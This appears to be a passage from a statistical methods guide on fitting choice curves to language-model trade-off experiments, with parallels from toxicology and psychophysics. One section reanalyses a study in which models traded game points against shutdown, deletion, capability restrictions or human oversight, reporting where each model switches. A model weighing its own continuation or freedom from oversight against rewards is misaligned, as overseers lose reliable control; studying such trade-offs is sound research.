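The 300 answers do not rule out any of these curves. The logistic curve on a linear axis fits worst, with a deviance of 1.6. With one degree of freedom, sampling noise alone produces a deviance at least that large in about one experiment in five. If the shares stayed the same, the researcher would need about 240 answers at each of these three stakes to reject the linear axis, and about 2,200 to reject either asymmetric link. No number of answers at these stakes would distinguish logistic from probit, because both curves pass exactly through all three shares.

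### Where the gap comes from

For any link, the stake at which the fitted curve reaches a share $p$ is

$$x_p = \frac{F^{-1}(p) - b_0}{b_1}$$

where $x_p$ is on the chosen axis. Comparing the logistic and probit curves on the logarithmic axis shows how a small disagreement grows.

The link function determines how far 99 percent is from 50 percent. On the logistic scale, a share of 73 percent is at 0.995 and 99 percent is at 4.595, which is 4.62 times as far from 50 percent. On the probit scale, they are at 0.613 and 2.326, a ratio of 3.80.

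Doubling the stake from $8 to $16 raised the share from 50 to 73 percent. Fitted to that increase, the logistic curve reaches 99 percent after 4.62 doublings from $8, and the probit curve reaches it after 3.80.

Finally, we convert the doublings on the logarithmic axis back into dollars. Multiplying $8 by $2^{4.62}$ gives $197, and multiplying it by $2^{3.80}$ gives $111, so a difference of 0.82 doublings is a factor of 1.8 in dollars. At 99.9 percent, the curves differ by 1.9 doublings, or a factor of 3.7. Steps on a linear axis add dollars instead of multiplying them, so the linear curve reaches 99.9 percent at only $53.

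The curves also give different predictions at a given stake. At a loss of $100, the log-log curve predicts that the assistant stays quiet in 1 case in 20, the logistic curve on a logarithmic axis 1 in 38, the probit 1 in 78, the complementary log-log curve 1 in 4,900, and the curve on a linear axis 1 in 1.9 million. Any of them is enough to show that the assistant usually speaks up, but a company with millions of users can't use any of them to estimate how many will lose $100 while the assistant stays quiet.

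Extrapolating downwards can even give a meaningless answer. The linear curve reaches 1 percent at a loss of −$19.60.

Temperature also matters because it changes the slope. If these were single-letter answers, halving the temperature would make the logistic curve on the logarithmic axis reach 99 percent at $40 instead of $197.

### When the crossing itself is outside the range

An exchange rate normally comes from the 50 percent point, which is safe as long as the test has stakes on both sides of it. Suppose the researcher had stopped at $4. The dinner data then consist of 5, 12 and 27 decisions to act, out of 100 each, at $1, $2 and $4. Again, none of the five curves fits badly, but their indifference points are now well apart:

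| Curve | Indifference point from $1, $2 and $4 |
| --- | --- |
| Logistic, linear axis | $5.60 |
| Complementary log-log, logarithmic axis | $7.30 |
| Logistic, logarithmic axis | $8.10 |
| Probit, logarithmic axis | $9.10 |
| Log-log, logarithmic axis | $11.90 |

The linear axis gave $13.30 when the ladder went up to $64, so its error has changed direction. A researcher therefore can't correct for the wrong axis by assuming it always overstates the price.

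### Switch points beyond the end of the scale

*Beyond Mimicry* contains many crossings of this sort. Mikaelson and colleagues tested eight models in six versions of the points game. In five of them, choosing the highest-scoring option brought a loss of GPU capacity, a capability restriction, a shutdown, a period of human oversight or a risk of deletion. In the sixth, a lower-scoring option brought free time. Each model answered 50 times at every rank from 0 (none) to 10. The logistic fits had these results for the 48 pairs of model and scenario:

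| Result of the fit | Pairs |
| --- | --- |
| No slope reported | 17 |
| Slope not significant, switch point outside 0–10 | 8 |
| Slope significant, switch point outside 0–10 | 7 |
| Slope significant, switch point inside 0–10 | 16 |

(Mikaelson and colleagues give 15 for the last group in their text, but their table of coefficients has 16.)

The most extreme switch points are 68.83, for GPT-3.5 Turbo and human oversight, and −51.07, for the same model and free time. The fitted slopes are 0.03 and −0.01 per rank, and neither is distinguishable from zero. Dividing by a slope this close to zero can put the switch point almost anywhere.

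The third row contains seven significant slopes. A significance test on the slope checks whether the choice share changes with the rank, not whether it ever reaches one half. GPT-5's slope for capability restrictions is −0.20, with a p-value of about 0.00002, and its switch point is 15.97. These two numbers imply a fitted curve that falls from 96 percent at rank 0 to 77 percent at rank 10. So GPT-5 took the points less often as the restriction grew, but still took them most of the time at the top of the scale. The prompt describes rank 10 as the longest interval imaginable, so a switch point six ranks higher doesn't correspond to any restriction.

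Some curves with significant slopes have negative switch points. For GPT-4o and shutdown, the switch point is −5.56, and on the fitted curve the model chooses the highest-scoring option only about 10 percent of the time at rank 0, where no shutdown follows. The model was apparently reacting to the mention of shutdown, and −5.56 can't be read as the amount of shutdown it would accept for a point.

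Mikaelson and colleagues also ran the game with an added sentence saying it was the final round, collecting 10 answers per rank. GPT-4o's switch point for GPU capacity moved only from 2.27 to 2.26, while GPT-5's moved from 16.42 to −27.85. But GPT-5's fitted curve stayed above 90 percent at every rank in both versions, so its behaviour had changed very little. Its switch point jumped because its slope changed sign, from −0.40 to 0.09. As a slope approaches zero, the switch point moves towards infinity in one direction, and once the slope changes sign, it comes back from infinity in the other direction.

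### Why 0.50 and 4.50 are really gaps

Switch points inside the scale can also be less precise than they look. For deletion, Claude Opus 4.1 has a switch point of 0.50 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 has one of 4.50, but both models' answers separate perfectly. Opus chose the highest-scoring option every time at rank 0 and never from rank 1 upwards, while Sonnet chose it every time up to rank 4 and never from rank 5 upwards. The answers therefore show only that Opus switches somewhere between ranks 0 and 1, and Sonnet somewhere between ranks 4 and 5.

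Maximum likelihood has no finite solution for such data. A steeper curve always fits better, and once it is steep enough, a crossing at 4.1 fits as well as one at 4.9. The software eventually stops and reports a crossing, usually near the middle of the gap. The data show only that Sonnet switches somewhere between ranks 4 and 5. Asking 1,000 more times at those two ranks would not narrow this range, but asking at an intermediate risk of deletion would.

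The p-values don't help here. Mikaelson and colleagues assigned a p-value of zero whenever their software reported perfect separation, so the "p < 10⁻³⁰⁰" next to both switch points is not a test result. In the final-round version, Sonnet's answers again separated perfectly, between ranks 3 and 4, and the table lists a switch point of 3.50 with a p-value of 0.998. The usual test divides the slope by its standard error, which becomes enormous under perfect separation. The same sharp switch can therefore have a p-value of zero or nearly one, depending on how the software handles perfect separation.

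Besides testing for significance, Mikaelson and colleagues classified the raw shares by how much they changed, how much low and high ranks differed, and whether the change was orderly. Only five of the 48 pairs met their standard for a coherent trade-off. One changed gradually and four switched sharply, including the two deletion cases above.

### Toxicology and the safe dose

Toxicologists have argued about this kind of extrapolation since the early 1960s. A laboratory can test several high doses of a chemical on a few dozen animals per dose, but regulators want to know which dose is safe for millions of people. No affordable experiment can directly measure a one-in-a-million risk.

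A report by the UK's Food Standards Agency describes an early proposal to calculate a "virtually safe dose", where the risk would be tiny, such as 1 in 100 million. Its proposers extended a probit line down from the experimental doses, a method they considered cautious.

How cautious the extrapolation is depends on the link function. Suppose that a dose causes tumours in 1 percent of animals and that the probit line rises by one unit for every tenfold increase in dose. Reducing the risk to 1 in 100 million then requires a dose about 1,900 times lower. With the closest logistic curve, whose slope is 1.7 times as large, the dose has to be 136 million times lower.

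Real data show the same disagreement. *Problems of Risk Estimation* (1980), a chapter of the US National Academy of Sciences' *Drinking Water and Health*, fitted two curves to the effect of the dioxin TCDD on the weight of the thymus, an organ of the immune system. One was log-normal and the other log-logistic, the counterparts of the first two rows in the table of five curves. At a daily intake 100 times below the level that had shown no harm, they predicted these reductions in weight:

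| Animals | Log-normal | Log-logistic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Male rats | 0.0004% | 0.02% |
| Female rats | 0.19% | 0.87% |

The predictions for male rats differ by a factor of 50. Here all four reductions are small enough to seem harmless on average, although according to the chapter, a small change in the average can matter for the most sensitive individuals.

Sampling error alone can make extrapolation just as unreliable. The same chapter fitted a log-logistic curve to brain lesions in rats fed the disinfectant hexachlorophene. Lesions appeared at only two total doses, in 10 of 20 rats at one and 3 of 20 at the other. For a lifetime exposure below the lowest dose in the experiment by less than a factor of three, the curve gave a risk of 3.3 in 100,000, with a 95 percent interval from 3 in 100 million to 9.5 percent.

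A straight line from the observed effect down to zero can underestimate the effects in between, although it is meant to be a simple, cautious estimate because real curves are thought to usually bend below it. Stenbäck, Peto and Shubik (1981), in *Initiation and promotion at different ages and doses in 2200 mice*, applied a carcinogen to mouse skin and then, in some of the mice, a second substance that promotes tumours. In mice that received both, cutting the dose of carcinogen by a factor of 30 reduced the effect only by a factor of 3. A straight line from the high doses would have understated the risk at very low doses by a factor of ten or more.

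The *State-of-the-Science Workshop Report* says that most participants in a workshop on low doses favoured a straight line as the default for whole populations, for both cancer and other diseases, unless there is a model based on the biological mechanism or enough data to choose something else. They argued that a population's curve tends to be straighter, even if each individual has a threshold, because people differ in sensitivity and because a chemical adds to existing disease and exposure. Rhomberg (2009), in *Linear Low-Dose Extrapolation for Noncancer Responses Is Not Generally Appropriate*, objected that this default would overturn decades of practice for diseases other than cancer, and that the arguments for it had not received enough scrutiny.

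Both sides argued about biology because the fit at high doses could not show which was right. For language models, a similar argument would have to be about how a model arrives at its answers. Softmax is a reason to use the logistic link for single-letter answers, but it doesn't determine the stakes scale. The two logistic curves in the table of five reach 99.9 percent at $53 and $985.

Toxicologists also found a way to avoid most of the problem. Crump (1984) proposed the *benchmark dose*, a lower confidence limit on the dose that raises the response rate by a modest amount, such as 1 or 10 percentage points. This dose is usually not far below the tested ones, so it normally depends little on the choice of curve. Regulators can then apply a safety margin as an explicit policy choice instead of leaving it implicit in the curve's tail.

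The same idea applies to trade-off curves. In the three-stake example, all five curves reach a share of 70 percent between $14.40 and $14.70. They agree closely because 70 percent is near an observed share. A researcher who wants the stake at which the assistant "usually" interrupts could therefore report the 70 percent point instead of the 99 percent point.

### Averaging over several curves

If several curves fit, it seems natural to average them. *Model averaging* takes the average of the curves' estimates, weighted by how well each curve fits the data. Because the five curves have two coefficients each, a common choice is a weight proportional to $e^{-D/2}$, where $D$ is the curve's deviance. The logistic and probit curves on the logarithmic axis get 23 percent each, the two asymmetric curves get 21 percent each, and the curve on the linear axis gets 10 percent.

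| Averaged stake | All five curves | Without the log-log curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | $8.13 | $8.27 |
| 99.9% | $1,370 | $400 |

Averaging the curves works well for the indifference point, where they nearly agree. For the 99.9 percent stake, the average depends mainly on whether the researcher included the log-log curve. The weights come from the fit at $4, $8 and $16, and a curve that fits well there can be wrong by a factor of ten at $1,000.

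Das (2016), in *Benchmark Dose Estimation using a Family of Link Functions*, makes a related criticism. Averaging over a fixed list helps only if something on the list is close to the truth. Das recommends a link with adjustable tails, from a family that Stukel proposed in 1988. It bends the straight line $\eta = b_0 + b_1x$ before putting it into the logistic function. Where $\eta$ is positive, the bent version is

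$$G(\eta) = \begin{cases} (e^{\alpha\eta}-1)/\alpha & \alpha > 0 \\ \eta & \alpha = 0 \\ -\ln(1-\alpha\eta)/\alpha & \alpha < 0 \end{cases}$$

The curve approaches 1 faster than the logistic curve when α is positive and more slowly when α is negative. A mirror-image formula with its own α covers the part below one half. Setting both α values to zero gives the logistic link, and setting both to about 0.165 gives nearly the probit. Values of 0.62 above one half and −0.037 below it approximate the complementary log-log link.

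Estimating the link works well when there are many stakes, including some with shares near 0 and 1. With only three stakes, it shows the uncertainty but can't reduce it. The curve can pass exactly through 27, 50 and 73 percent whether both α values are 0.5 or both are −0.5, but it reaches 99 percent at $62 in the first case and at about $120,000 in the second. The data contain only one share above one half, so they provide practically no information about how the curve bends above that point. As Das notes, estimating the link also makes the other coefficients less precise.

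### Intervals for a ratio

An indifference point needs an interval, and the usual "estimate plus or minus two standard errors" can be misleading for a ratio. The estimate may be close to normally distributed when the slope is well away from zero, but not when the slope might be zero. The statistician Edgar Fieller found a better method in the 1940s. For every candidate stake $x$, it asks whether the data are compatible with a crossing there. With a symmetric link, the 95 percent interval contains every $x$ for which

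$$|b_0 + b_1 x| \le 1.96\sqrt{V_0 + 2xC + x^2V_1}$$

Here $V_0$ and $V_1$ are the variances of the estimated intercept and slope, and $C$ is their covariance. The square root is the standard error of the line's height at $x$. For another share, such as 99 percent, $b_0$ becomes $b_0 - F^{-1}(0.99)$.

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic in $x$. Its solutions form an ordinary interval only if

$$g = \left(\frac{1.96\,\sqrt{V_1}}{b_1}\right)^2 < 1$$

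which is the same as saying that the slope differs significantly from zero at the 5 percent level. In the toxicity experiments listed in *Comparing lethal dose ratios using probit regression with arbitrary slopes*, g has values such as 0.05, 0.26 and 0.38. In the three-stake example it is about 0.10.

If g is above 1, the method returns either every stake or every stake except a stretch in the middle, rather than a finite interval. This happens for GPT-3.5 Turbo's shutdown slope, which has a p-value of 0.064. The model's switch point of 27.48 therefore has no finite 95 percent interval, which fairly reflects how uncertain the estimate is.

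A simpler rule has almost the same effect. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024), which estimates how much models would have a user pay for shorter flights or more storage, reports a ratio only if the price slope is negative and at least two standard errors from zero. This removes cases where the denominator might be zero, but not ratios well outside the tested range, which a significant slope can also produce. For GPT-5 and GPU capacity, rebuilding the curve from its published coefficients gives an interval of roughly 13 to 35, on a scale that stops at 10.

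Fieller's interval is honest about sampling error but assumes that the link and axis are right. The three-stake example shows how much that leaves out:

| Logistic fit | 95% interval for the 50% stake | 95% interval for the 99% stake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logarithmic axis | $6.70 to $9.60 | $90 to $860 |
| Linear axis | $7.60 to $10.90 | $31 to $52 |

The two curves give overlapping intervals for the indifference point but not for the 99 percent stake, although both were fitted to the same 300 answers and neither fits badly enough to be rejected. Publishing either interval for the 99 percent stake as "the 95 percent interval" greatly overstates what is known.

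### Reporting a bound

Often the best answer is a bound. The model in the three-stake example interrupted 73 times out of 100 at $16, so the loss at which it interrupts 99 percent of the time is above $16. This bound doesn't depend on the link function or the stakes scale. It assumes only that a larger loss doesn't make the model less likely to interrupt. The same assumption can bound the indifference point if a model still interrupts more than half the time at the lowest stake, or less than half the time at the highest.

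In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) asked six models to advise a household on whether to vote for cleaner rivers at an annual tax between $20 and $3,000. Their main measure of willingness to pay is the first tax at which fewer than half of the answers are "yes". If half or more are still "yes" at $3,000, they record only that the value is above the range. In a separate table of logistic estimates, they mark every value above $3,000 and leave the cell blank where the curve is flat. The marked values are between $3,143 and $3,439, only slightly above the tested range.

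Bounds are enough for many comparisons. If one river policy is worth more than $3,000 to a model and another is worth $1,200, the first ranks higher. When both are above $3,000, Alexander and Kling leave the comparison unscored. A study with a low ceiling therefore reveals little about the models or households that would pay the most. At a household income of $200,000, many of the values in Alexander and Kling's study were above the top tax.

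*Cash or Comfort?* similarly reports prices outside its range of euro amounts as "< 0.10" or "> 10³", but treats those bounds as exact prices when averaging. Software can help prevent such mistakes. The statistics program MedCalc, for example, prints every value outside the observed range in light grey in its table of doses.

A bound can still mislead if the model isn't responding to the stake at all. In Alexander and Kling's survey, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted "yes" in all 600 of its first answers, even at $3,000 a year on an income of $75,000. These votes are better described as showing no response to price in this format than as a valuation above $3,000, because when Alexander and Kling asked Haiku for the highest acceptable tax, at an income of $100,000, its median answers were between $575 and $1,650.

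Researchers can check whether an indifference point reflects a trade-off by changing something that ought to move it. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) used two versions of a bargaining game in which a model could accept or reject an offer, with a different payoff for rejecting in each. Three of the twelve models had no threshold in either version. One of these accepted every offer, taking 10 points instead of a guaranteed 40 in all 540 games. Only one model had its threshold where the payoff for rejecting required. Another model's threshold matched the typical human one instead of the one the payoffs called for, so even a crossing well inside the tested range may not reflect a trade-off.

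If a bound is too loose for the purpose, testing more stakes can tighten it. In the three-stake example, 100 further answers at $64 should include about eight decisions to stay quiet if the log-log curve is right, five if the logistic curve on a logarithmic axis is right, three if the probit is right, and fewer than one if either of the other two is right. Those answers would eliminate some of the most extreme predictions but would not settle the choice between logistic and probit.

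Where the stakes are placed matters as much as how many there are. Wiens and Li (2012), in *A robust treatment of a dose–response study*, compared ways of distributing 33 observations in a hearing experiment. Placing 31 of them at the expected halfway point was best for estimating the halfway point. But for estimating the whole range between 25 and 75 percent, that design's squared error was 34 times that of the best design for that purpose, even though the link was correct.

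They also looked for designs that would tolerate a wrong link. If the logistic link was right, using eight levels instead of three raised the curve's error between 25 and 75 percent by only 6 percent. If the true link could be as far from the logistic as the probit is, the worst-case error was six times smaller with eight levels. Spreading the stakes out therefore protects against a wrong link with little loss of accuracy, and since a language model can answer thousands of questions in an afternoon, there is rarely a good reason not to do it.

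## What if the answers do not follow a smooth S-curve?

The curves so far rise smoothly from 0 to 1, but real choice shares may level off early, jump, stay near one half over a wide range, or drop at one particular stake. The software will usually still return a slope and an indifference point, even though no standard link function or stakes scale can reproduce these patterns.

### Plateaus

A *lapse* is an answer that does not depend on the stake. Suppose an assistant in the dinner dilemma switches quite sharply to interrupting at a loss of about $8. In 100 runs at each loss of $1, $2, $4, $8, $16, $32 and $64, it interrupts 0, 0, 5, 50, 95, 100 and 100 times. If it also declines to decide in about 5 percent of runs, whatever the loss, and the researcher counts those refusals as not interrupting, the counts become 0, 0, 5, 48, 90, 95 and 95.

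The table shows logistic fits on a logarithmic axis. The third row uses stakes from $4 to $512, with 95 interruptions at each stake of $32 or more.

| Data and fit | Slope per doubling | Indifference point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No refusals | 3.05 | $8.00 |
| Refusals, ordinary fit, $1 to $64 | 1.86 | $9.00 |
| Refusals, ordinary fit, $4 to $512 | 0.98 | $8.80 |
| Refusals, fit with a lapse rate, $1 to $64 | 2.97 | $8.00 |

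The indifference point moves by about a tenth, but the slope falls by 39 percent, and by two thirds with the longer ladder. The curve for the longer ladder is plainly wrong near the switch, because it predicts 25 interruptions at $4 and the assistant made only five.

The high-stakes answers flatten the fitted curve because maximum likelihood heavily penalizes a curve that gives observed answers a very low probability. A curve with a slope of 3.05 predicts that the assistant will stay quiet at $512 about once in 90 million runs, but it did so five times in 100. Making those five answers less improbable requires a curve that is flatter everywhere.

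The remedy is to let the curve level off before it reaches 0 or 1:

$$P = g + (1-g-l)\,F(b_0+b_1x)$$

Here $g$ is the share of interruptions that remains when almost nothing is at stake, and $l$ is how far the share falls short of 1 when the stake is enormous. In the example, $g$ is 0 and $l$ is about 0.05. If lapses are coin tosses instead of refusals, $g$ and $l$ are equal. An ordinary fit would still underestimate the slope, but it would get the indifference point right if the stakes were symmetric around it.

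When the model includes lapses, "the stake at one half" can mean two things. $F$ reaches one half at $8.00, where the answers that respond to the stake are evenly split. $P$ reaches one half at $8.20, where the assistant interrupts in half of all runs. With 30 percent refusals, $F$ would still reach one half at $8.00, but $P$ would reach it at about $9.90. With more than 50 percent, $P$ would never reach one half. Exchange rates should be calculated from $F$, while $P$ should be used to predict behaviour.

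Psychologists ran into this problem with human observers, who sometimes lapse by blinking or pressing the wrong key. Wichmann and Hill (2000), in *The psychometric function I*, describe an observer who looks for a faint stimulus at six strengths, 50 times each. Changing one answer at the highest strength from right to wrong cut the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560. When they let the lapse rate vary in the fit, the slope with the same wrong answer was 1.062.

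They then simulated 672,000 experiments with lapse rates from 0 to 5 percent. Assuming no lapses made the estimated slope up to 30 percent too shallow and shifted the estimated threshold by up to 8 percent of the stimulus range. More trials reduced the random error but not the bias, so with 960 trials the true value often lay outside the 95 percent interval. This is a particular danger with language models, because a researcher can easily collect thousands of answers and get a very narrow interval around a wrong slope.

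Wichmann and Hill recommend estimating the lapse rate but limiting it to between 0 and 0.06. They write that an observer who lapses more often needs encouragement or replacement. That limit is too low for a model that refuses a fifth of all questions. It is better to count the refusals, which are usually easy to recognise in the text, and either model them separately or set the limit to match their frequency. If refusals become more common as the stake rises, they are not lapses, and the formula above does not apply.

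### When the data cannot determine the lapse rate

Adding $g$ and $l$ to the fit helps only if some stakes are high or low enough to show the plateaus. Palamedes' *Oh, that pesky lapse rate* shows this with 3,000 simulated trials from an observer who never lapses. All trials were at levels where the observer was right less than 90 percent of the time. The best fit had a lapse rate of 6.6 percent, a threshold of −0.29 instead of 0, and a slope of 1.27 instead of 1. Curves with lapse rates of 0, 6.6 and 10 percent were nearly identical over the tested levels and separated only above them.

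The same thing happens with the gentler dinner data from the last section, where the assistant interrupted in 27, 50 and 73 of 100 runs at $4, $8 and $16. If we assume no lapses, the indifference point $F$ is $8.00. If we assume that the curve levels off at 90 percent, $F$ is $6.80, and the deviance is only 0.07. We have almost no basis in the 300 answers for preferring one fit to the other.

Palamedes suggests adding "free trials" at a level so high that any wrong answer must be a lapse. In the dinner dilemma, that could mean asking 100 times about a loss of $10,000. Palamedes also suggests estimating one lapse rate for several conditions together. For language models, sharing a lapse rate between stakes in one dilemma seems safer than sharing it between dilemmas, because a model may refuse one topic far more often than another.

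A third option is a *penalised fit*, which reduces the likelihood of implausible parameter values. In *Fitting the psychometric function*, Treutwein and Strasburger use the formula above with a prior distribution on each of its four parameters, favouring lapse rates from 0 to 5 percent. They respond to the common objection that priors are subjective by arguing that the usual alternatives also make assumptions. Fixing the lapse rate at zero assumes certainty that it is zero, and leaving it completely free assumes that a rate of 90 percent is as plausible as 1 percent.

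### Lapses and preferences in one model

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* applies this idea to three open-weight models that play games about money and the environment. It estimates the models' preferences together with a lapse rate $\epsilon$ and a precision $\beta$, which plays the part of the slope. Leaving out the terms for planning and for repeating earlier moves, the probability of choosing option $a$ is

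$$P(a) = (1-\epsilon)\,\frac{e^{\beta q_a}}{\sum_{k} e^{\beta q_k}} + \frac{\epsilon}{n}$$

where $q_a$ is the option's value and $n$ is the number of options. With two options this is the lapse formula with a logistic link and $g = l = \epsilon/2$.

Low precision and lapses can both make a model choose the worse option. Low precision causes errors mostly when the options are close in value, while a lapse is just as likely when one option is disastrous. To tell them apart, the researchers repeated 100 of their 500 scenarios ten times each. They also used priors that favour consistent choices and few lapses.

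The full model predicted new choices better than one that estimated only preferences and assumed nearly perfect choice. That comparison removed lapses, imprecision and short-sighted planning all at once, so it doesn't show how much the lapse term contributed. The paper also cautions that fitting everything jointly does not guarantee a unique separation between what a model values and how well it chooses. Its lapses spread evenly over all options, so they cannot represent a one-sided habit such as refusing. (The researchers retried invalid answers up to three times and then discarded them.)

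### A shelf at one half

If a model strongly prefers the option listed first, asking in both orders and pooling the answers creates a new problem. In the confidence dilemma, suppose the first-listed option gets a bonus of 4 on the logit scale:

| Stake | "Tell" listed first | "Tell" listed second | Average | No order effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| $200 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
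| $582 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $1,600 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| $5,000 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.98 |

For losses from $200 to $1,600, the model almost always picks whichever option comes first. This keeps the average close to one half, as it would be if the model found the two options about equally good.

Fitting one logistic curve to such averages at the six original stakes gives a slope of about 0.8 instead of 4.33. The indifference point stays near $590 because the example is symmetric, but it is now sensitive to small changes in the answers. On the shelf, a drop of two percentage points in the average share moves the crossing from $582 to about $980. If the model always picked the first option at every tested stake, the average would be exactly one half throughout and there would be no crossing.

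The solution is to keep the two orders apart in the fit:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = b_0 + b_1x + b_2z$$

Here $z$ is 1 when telling is listed first and −1 when it is second. The coefficient $b_2$ absorbs the bonus, and $-b_0/b_1$ is again the indifference point. It lies midway between the two orders' crossings, which are at about $70 and $4,900 in this example. The ladder therefore has to be wide enough to include both crossings, and the bonus has to be about the same size at every stake. Plotting the two orders separately is a quick way to check.

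*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* lists the order of the options as one factor that might change a model's willingness to pay.

### Abrupt steps

Suppose a model never interrupts at $4 or $8 and always interrupts at $16 and $32, with 50 runs at each amount. This is *perfect separation*, as with the two switch points for deletion in *Beyond Mimicry*, so no finite slope fits best. If the curve crosses 50 percent halfway between $8 and $16 on the logarithmic axis, a slope of 5 per doubling gives these 200 answers a probability of 0.04 percent. A slope of 10 gives them 51 percent, 15 gives 95 percent, and 20 gives 99.5 percent.

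A penalty makes the slope finite. The simplest one adds half an imaginary answer to each side at every stake, so that 0 out of 50 becomes 0.5 out of 51. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* does this when it calculates scores from other benchmarks, where some models always or never act. Firth's penalty, which is also common, adds only as many imaginary answers in total as the curve has coefficients and puts most of them at the stakes where they influence the fit most.

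Adding half an answer to each side makes the slope finite, but its value then depends on how many times the researcher asked. In this example, the slope is 6.4 per doubling with 50 answers at each stake. With 500 answers and the same perfect switch, it would be 11, even though the model's behavior is the same. It is more honest to report a switch "between $8 and $16" and to give no slope.

Researchers can shrink the gap by testing many stakes. *Cash or Comfort?* asked six models from 2024 or early 2025 whether to accept money on a user's behalf in return for a longer wait, a longer walk, a late meal or an electric shock. For each discomfort, the rewards ran from €0.10 to €1,000 in 100 logarithmic steps, with five answers at each step. The researchers fitted a logistic curve to these answers, then refitted it to 2,000 bootstrap samples (random redraws from the same answers) to see how much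 the estimated price of the discomfort varied.

Most of the models switched answers abruptly as the reward rose. For a 60-minute wait, Llama 3.3 70B had a price of €0.96 with a standard deviation of 0.0. The price was the same when the prompt mentioned a man, a woman, a doctor, a lawyer or a hairdresser. Neighbouring rewards on this ladder are about 10 percent apart, so a price of €0.96 probably means the model switched between the last reward below €1 and the next one up. Redrawing the answers cannot show where in that gap the model would switch, so the standard deviation leaves out the main uncertainty.

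The paper's text does not state whether the regression used the reward or its logarithm. It most likely used the logarithm, because the fitted curves look like ordinary logistic curves when plotted against "log(Reward)". That axis runs from −1 to 3, the base-10 logarithms of €0.10 and €1,000. The standard deviations in the main results are weak further evidence. For prices between €5 and €55, they are about 6 to 11 percent of the price, but logarithmically spaced rewards would tend to produce proportional errors whichever scale the regression used.

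### Reversals at particular stakes

The same study found that some models accepted a range of rewards but tended to refuse at exactly €10, €100 and €1,000. The effect was clearest for DeepSeek V3 when the user had to wait for an appointment, and for Llama when the user had to wait for food.

A single reversal can distort the fit more than a plateau. Suppose that in the sharp dinner example without refusals, the assistant interrupts in only 20 of 100 runs at $32, although it does so in 95 at $16 and all 100 at $64. The indifference point of the logistic fit rises from $8.00 to $14.60, and the slope falls from 3.05 to 0.93. The fitted curve then puts the assistant close to indifference at $16, even though it interrupted in 95 of the 100 runs at that amount.

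Round numbers are especially risky because researchers like to use them. If a model would accept any amount above €2 except exactly €10, €100 and €1,000, it would refuse every offer on a ladder of €0.10, €1, €10, €100 and €1,000, and the researcher would report a price above €1,000. Adding €9.50 and €10.50 to the ladder would expose the problem with little extra work.

Another reversal in *Cash or Comfort?* occurs when the user has nothing to lose. Every model was reluctant to accept money for no inconvenience in at least one of the four scenarios, and some refused €1,000 for waiting zero minutes. When the researchers asked why, models often answered that the offer was suspicious. People are also known to distrust free money. Answers based on a suspected catch don't measure how a model trades money against a zero-minute wait, so they don't belong in the fit. This problem doesn't directly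 affect the study's prices, which come from fixed inconveniences such as 60 minutes or 5 kilometres. But a fit that varied both time and money and included the zero-minute offers could wrongly suggest that the model prefers some waiting to none.

The same suspicion could affect the free trials that help estimate a lapse rate. A model might doubt a story in which leaving a dinner undisturbed leads to a $10,000 loss. If it stays quiet for that reason, its answers are weak evidence of how often it lapses at ordinary stakes.

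Letting the models reason in writing before answering mostly removed the refusals of free money and greatly reduced the reversals at powers of ten. It also made the boundary noisier in all six models and lowered the price of an hour's wait, for Mixtral from €7.95 to €0.55. Because written reasoning also changes the exchange rate, it isn't a neutral way to clean up a curve.

### Flat shares and bounds

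Some models did not switch within the range. Mixtral accepted practically any reward for an hour's wait for food and refused every reward for a shock at 50 percent of the user's pain tolerance. It also refused €1,000 for a shock at 10 percent, so a rule against accepting pain for money may explain its refusals better than a very high asking price does.

The study's averages treat bounds as exact prices, so flat shares can dominate them. The average price of an hour's wait over the six models was €4.56 in English and €335.94 in Chinese, an apparent 74-fold increase that comes almost entirely from Llama and Mixtral, whose Chinese prices are both "> 10³". For the other four models, the average fell from €4.61 to about €3.92. It is important that two models stopped accepting money in Chinese, but an average price is the wrong way to express this. A median would at least not depend on whether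 the researcher enters the bound as €1,000 or €1 million.

### Monotone curves without a fixed shape

A researcher who does not trust any S-shape can make the weaker assumption that the share never falls as the stake rises. The usual procedure, *isotonic regression*, starts at the lowest stake and compares each share with the one before it. If a share is lower, the procedure replaces both with their average, weighted by the number of answers. It continues until no share is lower than the one before it.

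For the dinner data with the reversal at $32, the method changes the shares from 0, 0, 0.05, 0.50, 0.95, 0.20 and 1 to 0, 0, 0.05, 0.50, 0.575, 0.575 and 1. The curve reaches one half at $8, compared with $14.60 for the logistic fit. The method can also fit plateaus and steps, because it does not force the curve to approach 0 or 1, or to have a finite slope.

However, the fitted curve is now flat between $16 and $32, at just above one half, which does not match the model's behavior at either stake. A plot of a monotone curve should therefore also show the raw shares.

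It also gives less information, because it has no slope parameter and implies only that the share does not fall beyond the tested stakes. The researcher still has to interpolate between the tested stakes. In the confidence dilemma, the share rises from 0.28 at $400 to 0.70 at $800, and a straight line between them crosses one half at $575 on a logarithmic axis and $610 on a linear one. The logistic estimate on a logarithmic axis was $582, so the two methods agree well when the shares do follow an S-curve.

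### A step between two plateaus

*Sensitivity or Criterion?* shows how misleading a logistic curve can be when its shape is wrong, although it fits the curves to decisions to act, not to value trade-offs. Each of its 1,880 questions describes a situation, such as a very dry room, and asks whether using a certain tool would be wise. Instead of a stake, each question has a score from −3 to 3 for how much closer the tool would bring things to normal. A humidifier that adds two steps of moisture to the very dry room scores 2.

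The study looked closely at 21 open-weight models whose fitted crossing was precise and inside this range. Their median share of "yes" answers hardly resembled an S-curve:

| Score | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of "yes" | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

The models' answers depended mostly on whether an action was harmful, and little on how harmful or helpful it was. A step function with one constant share on each side predicted new answers about as well as the logistic curve, which was reliably better for only 3 of the 21 models. For nine of the 21, the fitted curve crossed one half even though the observed share, after monotone smoothing, never reached it.

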